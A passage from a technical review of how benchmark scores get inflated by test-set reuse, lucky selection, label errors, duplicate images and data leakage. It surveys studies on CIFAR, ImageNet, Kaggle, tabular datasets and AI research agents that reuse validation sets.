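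In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy with choosing it by validation loss, the error measure that training tries to reduce. They used small networks on 26 tabular datasets and a large image network on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They trained with three kinds of loss and judged the results by accuracy and two other metrics. For each chosen checkpoint, they calculated how far its test score fell below the best test score at any epoch, as a fraction of that best score.

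When training ran to its full length, choosing by the metric of interest often did as well as choosing by validation loss, or better. When the same criterion also ended training after 20 epochs without improvement, choosing by accuracy or another metric could do worse than choosing by loss. This is probably because accuracy changes in steps. The smallest dataset left only 135 examples for validation, so one changed prediction moved accuracy by 0.74 percentage points, and accuracy could easily stay the same for 20 epochs while the network was still learning. Neither criterion was best in every setting. The measured shortfalls from the best test score are somewhat too large, because the best score over as many as 20,000 epochs is partly luck.

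### How much choosing by score inflates it

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the inflation directly in 36,000 neural networks. They used eight architectures on each of five tasks. For every architecture they made 30 new random splits into training, validation and test sets, and for every split they trained 30 networks with random hyperparameters and seeds. They then chose one of the 30 by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set:

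inflation = test score of the network chosen by test score − test score of the network chosen by validation score

The validation and test sets were random halves of the same held-out data, so swapping them changes nothing on average. The average inflation is therefore also the average validation-test gap of a network chosen properly by validation score. The table compares it with the standard error of a single score, calculated with the coin-toss formula:

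| Task | Test examples | Standard error | Average inflation | Range over architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 509 | 2.1 points | 1.8 points | 1.26–2.81 |
| MNIST-1D: digits turned into short signals | 736 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.72–1.56 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 750 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.99–1.58 |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 1,763 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.20–0.85 |
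| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 |

On every task, the average inflation was between about half and one standard error. Theory predicts about two standard errors for 30 equally good candidates with independent errors. The measured inflation was lower partly because the networks were tested on the same examples, and partly because many settings performed too poorly to be selected by luck. On CIFAR-10, the two rules picked the same network in almost half the runs.

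The extra points did not carry over to new data. On a separate set of 2,000 images resembling CIFAR-10, the networks chosen by test score averaged 86.12 percent accuracy, and those chosen by validation score averaged 86.16 percent.

When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every architecture on the test set, the rankings hardly changed. The order stayed the same on three tasks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbours swapped places. The scores within those pairs differed by far less than the variation between runs. When only one architecture was tuned on the test set and its rivals were tuned on validation data, it moved up the ranking in 18 of 40 cases. A leaderboard can therefore have roughly the right order even if every score is too high, provided that all competitors overfit to a similar degree. The researchers tested only random search over 30 settings and warn that methods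 that build on earlier results, including manual tuning, could inflate scores more.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, compared the inflation with the theoretical limit in their own automated machine learning (AutoML) system, which searches over many types of model and had scored every candidate on the test set. For the first K candidates in each search, they measured the gap between the best test score and the test score of the candidate that validation data would have picked. Averaged over 58 classification datasets, the gap was 0.11 points for 2 candidates, 0.13 for 10 and 0.27 for 80. The limit s√(2 ln k) from the previous section came to 1.30 points, about five times the gap for 80 candidates.

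Two things explain most of the discrepancy. Candidates scored on the same test rows share much of their luck, which shrinks the bias. The two figures also measure slightly different things. The limit applies to the winner's lead over equally good candidates, but Zhang and Zhao measured its lead over a candidate that was already well chosen. A smaller part of the discrepancy arises because they assumed 40 candidates when calculating the limit, although the median search reached only 16. With 16 candidates, the limit would be about 1.1 points.

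The inflation also varied widely between datasets. In a slightly larger group of 79 datasets, it was exactly zero on two thirds and reached 3.25 points on one. The models were mostly collections of decision trees, not neural networks. The re-run was still in progress when Zhang and Zhao published these figures.

Their audit also shows that a result can be inflated for reasons other than noise. The system had originally won 57.1 percent of 513 datasets against two established rivals. On the 143 datasets in the re-run, correcting the procedure reduced its share of wins from 59.4 to 34.3 percent. Choosing by test score explained only about 5 points of that fall. Most of the rest came from extra computing time, since the system had used a median of 120 seconds on a nominal budget of 60.

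### Selection, copies and preprocessing compared

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared many kinds of mistake on the same data, using 2,047 tabular datasets with two classes and a median of 1,901 rows. Each experiment ran a correct five-fold cross-validation and a second version with one deliberate flaw. The average changes in AUC were:

| Flaw | Change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 10 settings by test score | +0.040 |
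| Reporting the best of 10 seeds | +0.045 |
| Deciding when to stop training by test score | +0.008 |
| Copying 10% of test rows into training, for models that memorise easily | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Replacing categories with their average label, computed on all rows | +0.021 |
| Scaling and other preprocessing on all rows, without using labels | −0.007 to +0.001 |

Only part of the increase from choosing by test score is inflation. The rest is the real benefit of choosing a better model, because the correct version picked one of 19 settings at random. In the baseline, with only one setting to choose from, both versions should score the same on average, but the flawed version scored 0.021 lower. Roth attributes this to noise. Across 2,047 datasets, however, the average difference is about 25 standard errors from zero, so the correct version must have had some other advantage. The +0.040 could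 be off by a similar amount.

To separate luck from real improvement, Roth assumed that all seeds produce equally good models, so any gain from choosing a seed is luck. On that assumption, luck accounted for about 90 percent of the gain from choosing settings at around 2,000 rows and about 10 percent at 10,000 rows. Jordan's results support the assumption for fully trained image networks, but Roth did not test it for the models in this study.

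The change with dataset size is also suspiciously abrupt. The gain from choosing seeds fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. If it had shrunk with the square root of the sample size, as chance errors do, it would have fallen only to 0.037. Fewer datasets were large enough for the measurement at 5,000 rows, and these may differ from the rest. In a separate experiment, choosing the best of 10 seeds gained only 0.016 with random forests, which average many randomised decision trees, and nothing with logistic regression, which gives the same model for every seed. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain.

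The results for copied rows are consistent with the earlier argument about memorisation. With 10 percent of the rows copied, the effect was smallest for naive Bayes, a simple model based on class averages, and then logistic regression. It was larger for random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, and largest for single decision trees, which can fit every training row exactly.

When one class is rare, developers often duplicate its rows to balance the data. If they do this before splitting, they can accidentally put copies of the same row on both sides of the split. In Roth's experiments, this mistake raised AUC by 0.247 on samples of 50 rows and by 0.069 on samples of 2,000.

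Neural networks have ample capacity to exploit such leaks. As an extreme case, Fregonara and colleagues trained networks on the test set. The best reached 100 percent on CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D, and at least 98.9 percent on the language tasks. Choosing the best of 30 properly trained networks by test score improved the score less than a tenth as much. If enough test examples leak into training, the leakage can therefore inflate a score much more than lucky selection.

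Preprocessing had so little effect because scaling uses only averages and spreads, which a few extra rows barely change. Steps that use the labels are riskier. Replacing each category with its average label leaks the labels of the test rows, as the table shows. Using all the labels to choose input features made little difference on ordinary datasets, but added 0.018 on average when datasets had more than one feature for every ten rows.

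Roth also checked the confidence intervals that developers often report with cross-validation scores. Roth withheld half of each dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and calculated a 95 percent interval from the five scores. The AUC on the withheld half fell inside the interval only 55 percent of the time. Allowing for the uncertainty in estimating a standard deviation from five scores raised this to 70 percent. Using the standard deviation without dividing by √5 raised it to about 87 percent. The ordinary interval is too narrow because it treats the five scores as independent, although the five models share most of their training data.

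Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because the score on the withheld half has its own chance error. If the two halves have independent errors of equal size, even a perfect 95 percent interval would contain the withheld score only about 83 percent of the time. Estimating the spread from five values with the usual multiplier of 1.96 lowers that to about 76 percent. The observed 55 percent is still too low, but comparing it with 95 percent makes the intervals look worse than they are.

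### Why the sizes differ

Sample size explains most of the difference between tasks. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, the average inflation was 15 times as large on RTE as on CIFAR-10. The standard error of a score was nine times as large on RTE, so other causes account for the remaining factor of less than two.

The number of candidates matters less, as theory predicts. With the spread that Picard observed, the best of 10,000 seeds would beat the average by less than twice the margin of the best of 30.

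When candidates are similar in quality, luck determines which one wins, but the winner's lead is small if they also make the same errors. Fully trained networks that differ only in their seed are almost equal in quality but classify difficult images differently, so most of the winner's lead is luck. In a search over very different learning rates, a few settings are clearly better, and the same setting often scores best on both validation and test data.

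The studies also use different metrics and baselines. There is no general way to convert a gain of 0.040 in AUC into points of accuracy. Picard's 0.81-point lead is over the average seed, while the 0.12-point lead on CIFAR-10 is over a network that was already well chosen, so the second figure would be smaller even for the same set of networks. Choosing the metric after seeing the results is also a form of selection. When Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets, in 31 percent of cases the winner depended on which of six metrics was used.

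For a team with 1,000 validation photographs and accuracy near 90 percent, inflation of half to one standard error is about 0.5 to 0.9 points with 30 candidates. With 100 candidates, it would be perhaps 0.6 to 1.1 points if inflation grows with the number of candidates as theory predicts. These are averages over many searches. A winner that scores 3 points above the other networks is unusual, and its score could fall by more than these averages on new data.

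The tabular results are a less reliable guide to such a team's networks. Roth tested no neural networks, and the median dataset had fewer than 2,000 rows, compared with 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Random forests may also vary differently across seeds than networks do. Roth predicts that networks trained without regularisation would gain at least as much from copied rows as random forests. The experiments used exact or nearly exact copies of rows, but a photograph can leak in a cropped or recompressed form. How much a network gains then depends on whether it treats the two versions as the same picture.

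## What audits and new test sets found

Controlled experiments show how label errors, duplicate examples and lucky selection can distort a score. How much they have distorted published scores depends on the datasets developers use. Several groups have audited those datasets, and one built new versions of two well-known test sets.

### Wrong labels in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used a model to choose the examples worth checking:

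1. A model that has not trained on a test example predicts a probability for each possible label.
2. From all these predictions, the researchers estimate how often annotators recorded one label when another was correct. This gives an expected number of errors.
3. They flag that many examples, starting with those for which the model most strongly prefers a different label to the recorded one.
4. Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, look at each flagged example and choose the recorded label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three choose the recorded label, the example counts as an error.

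For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged examples.

On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the flagged errors. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the ten datasets. It ranged from 0.15 percent for MNIST to 10.1 percent for QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million sketches. The rate was 0.5 percent for CIFAR-10 and 5.8 percent for ImageNet.

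Not all of these labels are plainly wrong. Of the 2,916 errors in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a better label for 1,428. Another 597 photographs showed both objects. For the rest, neither label fit or the workers disagreed. The method also misses errors that the model does not flag. When experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they disputed 16 percent of the labels, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that closer to 20 percent of all ImageNet labels are wrong. In most of the disputed cases, both the recorded label and a second label were correct. The experts found a clearly better label for only 3.2 percent.

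These counts put an upper limit on how much accuracy a network could gain by repeating the known errors. The 1,428 clear errors make up 2.9 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation images, so a network that reproduced them all would gain 2.9 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, where the workers agreed on a better label for only 18 of 10,000 images, the gain would be 0.18 points, though undetected errors would raise both limits.

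### Which networks repeat the errors

To see which networks gain from wrong labels, Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 pretrained networks on the 1,428 photographs alone. NASNet, a large and accurate network, ranked first with the recorded labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. They saw the same tendency among 13 networks on CIFAR-10.

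None of these networks had trained on these photographs, so they cannot have got this result by memorising individual labels. The larger networks had probably learned systematic errors that the training and test labels share, like the mislabelled huskies in the earlier example. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that this is because larger networks can learn subtler patterns, including patterns of error. They also suggest that designers have spent years choosing architectures by their accuracy on the recorded labels, which favours architectures that reproduce the errors. The audit does not separate these two causes.

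The way the researchers found the errors may explain part of the reversal. They used a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, to flag the ImageNet photographs. For each of the 1,428 photographs, the corrected label is the one that network predicted and people chose over the recorded label. Any network that makes similar predictions will therefore do well on the corrected labels and badly on the recorded ones.

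On the full test sets, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking, because clear errors were so rare. To simulate a noisier dataset, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled photographs at random, which raised the share N of mislabelled ones. They then calculated each network's accuracy on the corrected labels:

accuracy = N × (accuracy on mislabelled photographs) + (1 − N) × (accuracy on the others)

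"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" reports that ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, scored with corrected labels, when the share of test examples that were originally mislabeled rises from 2.9 to about 9 percent. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when that share rises by 5 percentage points. In both cases, a team that chose by the original labels would still pick the larger network.

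The exact thresholds are doubtful. By the formula, a crossing at 9 percent requires ResNet-18's lead on the mislabelled photographs to be about ten times (0.91/0.09) ResNet-50's lead on the others. If ResNet-50 leads by 5 points on the correctly labelled photographs, ResNet-18 would have to lead by about 50 points on the mislabelled ones, which is hard to believe because ResNet-50 ranked second on them.

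Annotators can also leave patterns unrelated to errors. In some language datasets, they write part of each example as well as labelling it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) investigates annotator bias in datasets that include MNLI, on whether one sentence follows from another, and CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. If the same people wrote the training and test examples, a model could recognise a writer's style and guess the labels that writer tends to give. Its score would then be too high even if every label were correct. A team can check for this by holding out all examples from some annotators.

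### Copied images in CIFAR

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for test images with copies in the training set. They trained a small network on each dataset and used its internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image. One annotator then compared the pairs by eye, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row.

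An audit found copies in the training set for 286 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 891 of CIFAR-100's 10,000. Including copies within the test sets raised the shares to 3.3 and 10 percent. Most pairs came from the same original photograph but differed in colour, scale or position, so a search for identical files would have missed them.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, compared each CIFAR-10 test image with its ten nearest neighbours instead of only the nearest, and counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose as duplicates. They found copies of about 800 test images, or 8 percent of the test set.

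Networks classify these copies almost perfectly, but they would have classified most of them correctly anyway. If a network would otherwise do as well on the copied images as on the rest, it gains

share of copies × (accuracy on copies − accuracy on other images)

Recht and colleagues did this calculation for a network that scores 93 percent on CIFAR-10. The same formula applies to Barz and Denzler's results for ResNet-110, a network with 110 layers:

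| Test set | Share of copies | Accuracy on copies | Accuracy on other images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues | 8% | 100% | 92.4% | 0.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Barz and Denzler | 2.9% | 100% | 94.6% | 0.2 points |
| CIFAR-100, Barz and Denzler | 8.9% | 97.1% | 71.7% | 2.3 points |

CIFAR-100 has the largest gain because networks find it harder, which leaves more room for memory to help.

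Barz and Denzler also replaced the copies with new images from the source that CIFAR's creators had used. The average error of six networks rose by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 points on CIFAR-100. The order of the networks stayed the same, except that two with almost equal scores on CIFAR-10 swapped places. The copies had therefore raised the scores of all six networks without giving any one much advantage over the others.

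Even these small increases overstate the effect of copies. ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.5 points, although the formula predicts only 0.2. To produce that rise, the network must have misclassified about 16 percent of the replacement images, compared with 5 percent of ordinary test images, so the replacements were evidently harder. Recht and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale when they built a whole new test set.

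### Brain scans and drone signals

Leaks outside CIFAR can be far more extensive and affect the score very differently. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited public collections of brain scans used to train tumour classifiers. In the most popular collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images, or 28.8 percent, had a near-identical copy in the training set. The researchers trained nine kinds of network, three times each, and measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, with and without the copied images. Without the copies, it was 0.9 points higher on average, and the best network scored 95.0 percent both ways.

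This does not prove that the networks gained nothing from the copies. If the copied scans were harder to classify than the others, that difficulty could have hidden a gain from memorization. Vangala and colleagues tried to measure the difficulty with a biomedical model and a general-purpose model, neither of which had trained on any of the scans. The biomedical model scored 3.5 points higher on the copied scans than on the others, while the general-purpose model scored 10.1 points lower. Removing the copies from the training set, retraining the networks, and scoring them on the same test images would answer the question more directly.

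Removing copies cannot fix the collection's other leaks. Of 201 test images that the researchers could trace to a patient, 192 had another image of the same patient in the training set. The scans without tumours also came from a different source than most of the scans with tumours. A classifier given only file information, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, detected tumours with a balanced accuracy of 95.9 percent. Using the scans themselves, ResNet-50 reached 96.7 percent and the best network reached 98.9 percent.

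The networks never receive the file information, but the source of a scan may also leave traces in its pixels, such as sharpness or framing. These traces would help the networks on every test image, copied or not. Vangala and colleagues also tested the networks on a second collection, after removing any overlap, and balanced accuracy fell by only 3 points on average. This is only weakly reassuring, because the second collection was one of the sources of the first.

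Leakage can account for the entire result when classifying drones by their radio signals. Datasets of these signals usually consist of a few long recordings cut into many short segments. If developers split the segments at random, a classifier can match a segment to its recording and reuse that recording's label. *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (Shulman, 2026) tested this on a public dataset with four recordings each of two drone models. Macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and averages over the classes, was 0.74 when segments of the same recording could fall on both sides of the split. When Shulman held out whole recordings, it fell to 0.46, slightly below the score of about 0.5 expected from guessing.

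A simulation shows how this can happen. Shulman generated segments from two classes that even the best possible classifier could tell apart only 65 percent of the time. Each recording also had a signature of its own, unrelated to its class. With eight recordings per class, a random forest gave these balanced accuracies:

| Strength of the signature | Segments split at random | Whole recordings held out |
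|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 62% |
| Moderate | 90% | 57% |
| Strong | 100% | 50% |

The signatures occupied 19 dimensions. When there are no more points than dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate the points by label, however the labels are assigned. Such a boundary can therefore sort all 16 recordings correctly without using any real difference between the classes.

Shulman also tested whether a classifier could detect that a drone was present. The AUC barely changed, from 0.985 to 0.978, but the dataset has only one recording without a drone. Segments from that recording stayed on both sides of the split, so detection may still depend on leakage. For identifying drone models, the 95 percent interval of 0.44 to 0.47 understates the uncertainty because it treats segments as independent, although they come from only eight recordings.

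The gain formula for copies helps explain why leakage mattered much more here than in CIFAR-10. Nearly every drone segment had closely related segments in the training set, and the classifier performed poorly without them. In CIFAR-10, few images had copies, and the networks were already accurate on the rest.

### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. To test how much this had inflated the scores, Recht and colleagues collected new images in the same way as the originals. For CIFAR-10, they returned to its source, 80 million tiny images, and matched the mix of search keywords, so that stealth bombers, for example, made up the same share of the airplanes. One researcher chose candidates and another reviewed them, as the original students and researchers had done. They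 did not run any classifier on the new CIFAR-10 images until the set was finished. For ImageNet, they took photographs from a similar period from Flickr and had Mechanical Turk workers check them.

The new sets had about 2,000 and 10,000 images. Every network scored lower on them:

| Dataset and network | Original test set | New test set | Drop | Drop on bell-curve scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 0.45 |
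| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points | 0.36 |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since the 95 percent intervals on the new sets extend only about 1 point either way. The remaining explanations are adaptive overfitting to the original test images and a difference between the old and new images.

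Recht and colleagues found that networks ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets as on the original ones, and that the best networks lost the fewest points. Each point of progress on the original test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The researchers argue that this pattern counts against overfitting. Later networks had benefited from more years of tuning on the original test sets, so if tuning had inflated the scores, these networks should have lost the most on new images, and progress should have levelled off.

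Counting in points flatters the best networks, because a network with few errors has fewer images at risk. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points, but its error rate almost tripled. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that allows for this. Each image has a difficulty and each network a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

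accuracy = Φ( (skill − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Converting each accuracy back to its z value gives a scale on which a harder test set with the same spread of difficulty moves every network down by the same amount. The last column of the table shows that the CIFAR-10 networks do move down by nearly the same amount, from the oldest methods to the newest.

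On ImageNet the shift grows slightly, from 0.31 for AlexNet to 0.36 for the best network. If the best network had shifted by only 0.31, it would have scored about 73.7 percent on the new images instead of 72.2. Extra tuning of newer networks might explain that 1.5-point difference, but it cannot explain most of the 10.7-point drop.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. If tuning had inflated every network's score by about the same amount, the order would also have stayed the same. Their earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone contains evidence against this. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they divided the training set into five parts, held out each part in turn, and trained on the other four together with the original test set. Networks overfitted to the original test images should have done worse on these other held-out images. They did slightly better:

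| Network | Original test set | Average over the five held-out parts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 96.2% |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 97.3% |

The check is imperfect because designers had also worked with the training images. But tuning to the original 10,000 test images evidently explains little of the 4 to 8 points these networks lost on the new set. Choosing new hyperparameters for a VGG network by its accuracy on the new images recovered only 0.6 points.

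The remaining explanation is that the new images were harder, and an experiment on ImageNet shows how easily this can happen. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who selected each photograph as an example of its class, then built three test sets from the same pool, removing incorrectly labelled photographs from all three. In the first set, which they had matched to the original test set, the share averaged 73 percent, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. In the second, the share averaged 85 percent and accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original. In the third, the share averaged 93 percent and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

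A large drop on new data does not prove that the original score was inflated. If other networks drop by a similar amount, the new data are probably harder. A drop specific to one network is better evidence that its score was too high.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Competitions avoid the problem of matching new images to old ones. Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine learning competitions, usually divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition and can adapt to it. They receive no feedback from the private part, which decides the final ranking.

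Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. For each of the 34 scored on accuracy, they averaged the gap between public and private scores over all submissions. Most averages fell within 2 points of zero, with about as many below zero as above. Five competitions had larger positive gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The others had very little data in at least one part, such as 90 public examples or recordings from only seven people. Results for four other metrics, including AUC, were similar.

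An average over all submissions could hide overfitting among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues separately examined the top 10 percent of submissions by public score. In the four largest competitions, public scores were about 1 point above the private scores in one, about 1 point below in another, and close to them in the other two. The competition with higher public scores had 59,657 public examples and accuracies around 55 percent, which gives a standard error of 0.2 points, too small for chance error in a single score to explain the gap. Selection and adaptive reuse may both have contributed.

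A finer test also found signs of mild overfitting. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues took the total number of errors and calculated how often a random split would produce as large a gap between the two parts. Improbably large gaps were more common than chance would predict, especially among the top submissions. They were rarer among each team's first submissions, which had had no chance to adapt. Test sets this large can make even tiny gaps statistically clear, and the researchers put the typical effect among the best submissions at less than 1 point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

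### Why heavy reuse did so little harm

In the theoretical worst case, someone reconstructs the test labels from exact scores, but developers seldom try to do this. Two other explanations concern the models and the tasks.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared the errors of 66 ImageNet networks. On average, two networks were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the photographs. Networks with the same accuracies but independent errors would have done so on 62 percent. For a typical accuracy of 75.6 percent, this implies a correlation of about 0.6 between two networks' errors. By the earlier formula, that correlation reduces selection bias by more than a third.

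Similarity between networks also tightens the union bound, which adds up the chances that each network's score is misleading. Suppose two networks have about the same true accuracy and get almost the same images right. If the first network's score is close to its true accuracy, the second's probably is too. The bound can therefore count a smaller number of representative networks in full and add only a little for each of the others.

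For ImageNet, this improvement matters less than the size of the test set. With 50,000 photographs, the ordinary union bound already guarantees, with 95 percent probability, that the scores of 257,397 networks fixed in advance are all within 1 point of their true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues prove that similarity can also limit the damage from adaptive reuse, but only if every network that developers might have tried is similar to one of a limited number of representatives. Researchers can't fully check this condition, because they can measure similarity only among networks that exist.

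The number of classes matters too. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, extended the theory of adaptive reuse from two labels to m. With two labels, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one. With 1,000 labels, it leaves 999 possibilities. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the labels and sees k scores on n examples, they prove that the inflation is at most of the order of

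√( k ln n / (nm) )

as long as k is not too large compared with n/m. Reaching a given inflation therefore takes at least m/2 times as many scores as with two labels, up to a constant factor. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

Real developers start with a good network, which narrows the plausible labels for each photograph. Feldman and colleagues used this in a deliberate attack on ImageNet that chose only between a network's two most likely labels. After 5,000 scores, their best attack had inflated accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A developer is unlikely to do this by accident. However, ImageNet's many classes cannot fully explain its lack of clear adaptive overfitting, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and showed none either.

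### Small test sets and known failures

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites the results of Recht, Roelofs and their colleagues as evidence that wide reuse of benchmarks did less harm than expected. Those results come mostly from large test sets and models built before 2020. They don't cover very small test sets or language models trained on web text, which may contain copies of test questions.

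A small private test set limits the evidence from text search. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a public ranking of search systems on 5,793 queries and a separate private set of 45 queries that competitors could not use for tuning. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the private queries, the leader of the public ranking came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric. That could be a sign of overfitting, but with 45 queries even the best system would often fail to come first.

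According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition built around abstract visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. At 50 percent accuracy, the standard error on 100 tasks is 5 points, so the best of 10,000 equally good entries with independent errors would score about 19 points too high. Real entries share many errors and differ in quality, so the actual inflation was probably much smaller, but the reassuring results from ImageNet do not carry over to a test set this small.

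Collections of known failures cannot show how common inflated scores are. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) displays the competitions with the largest average gaps between public and private scores, which illustrate what overfitting to a leaderboard can look like. Roelofs and colleagues included every competition that met fixed criteria, and found large gaps in five of the 34 that used accuracy. Their approach gives a rate, but only for popular competitions.

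The same limitation applies to Kapoor and Narayanan's survey of published papers affected by leakage. Such a survey can show that leakage occurs and what forms it takes, but not what share of papers have it. A hundred flawed papers could be half of the 200 that someone checked, or 1 percent of 10,000. Researchers are also more likely to check a paper when its results look too good or its data and code are public, so the share of flawed papers may be higher among those checked than in the field as a whole. The count also omits leaks that nobody has noticed. Estimating the true rate would require auditing a random sample of papers.

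## What AI research agents show about reused validation sets

Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting among people competing on Kaggle, but people test new models slowly. An AI research agent, a language model that writes and runs machine learning code by itself, can test hundreds of models in two days and use each score to decide what to try next. Researchers can also restart an agent with no memory of earlier scores, which they can't do with a person. This allows new experiments on adaptive reuse.

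### The keep-or-discard loop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a simple research agent called autoresearch in March 2026. It works on a 630-line program that trains a small language model. As VentureBeat describes it, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It reads the training code and thinks of a possible improvement, such as a different learning rate.
2. It edits the code and trains a model for a fixed time, typically five minutes.
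3. It reads the validation loss, which is the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of held-out text.
4. It keeps the change if the loss fell and undoes it otherwise.

In one night the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss by 2.8 percent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements.

A user on the project's discussion page asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. The agent's experiment loop is a clear case of adaptive reuse because the agent chooses each change after seeing earlier scores on the same held-out text.

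Karpathy told another user, who doubted that the improvement was noticeable, that the gains were "real and substantial". *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the 20 changes also made a larger model train 11 percent faster. This is better evidence than the loss itself, because changes that merely suited one validation set would be less likely to speed up a larger model. But the result is for all 20 changes together, so a few of them may do nothing. The newsletter writer adlrocha says in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not replicate in the next, which is what lucky selection would produce.

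In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) evaluated autoresearch and five other agents on test data that the agents never saw. Each agent worked on 18 research tasks three times, with 100 experiments per run. The researchers measured improvement over the starting code as a fraction of the metric's full range, so 0.01 is one percentage point of accuracy. Autoresearch improved the test score by 0.192 on average, and its validation and test improvements differed by 0.033 on average. For the other agents, the average difference was between 0.025 and 0.045.

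Even if autoresearch's average validation-test difference of 0.033 were all inflation, about 85 percent of its validation improvement would have carried over to the test set. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers averaged absolute differences, which count bad luck on the validation set as well as good luck. But on five of the 18 tasks, autoresearch's test improvement was smaller than 0.033, and a validation score alone could easily mislead a developer about gains that small.

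### A larger gap on Kaggle tasks

Other agents seemed to lose much more when they chose by validation score. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied agents on MLE-bench, a collection of past Kaggle competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its submission would have ranked high enough among the human entries. Each agent built up a set of candidate solutions and chose which to modify next by always improving the best one, searching a tree of alternatives, or imitating evolution.

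An agent finishes by submitting the candidate with the best validation score. When Toledo and colleagues instead picked the candidate with the best test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. No real competitor could do this, but the result suggests how much a better selection rule might raise medal rates. For comparison, their best combination of search method and editing steps raised the medal rate on an easier set of competitions by 8.1 points, from 39.6 to 47.7 percent.

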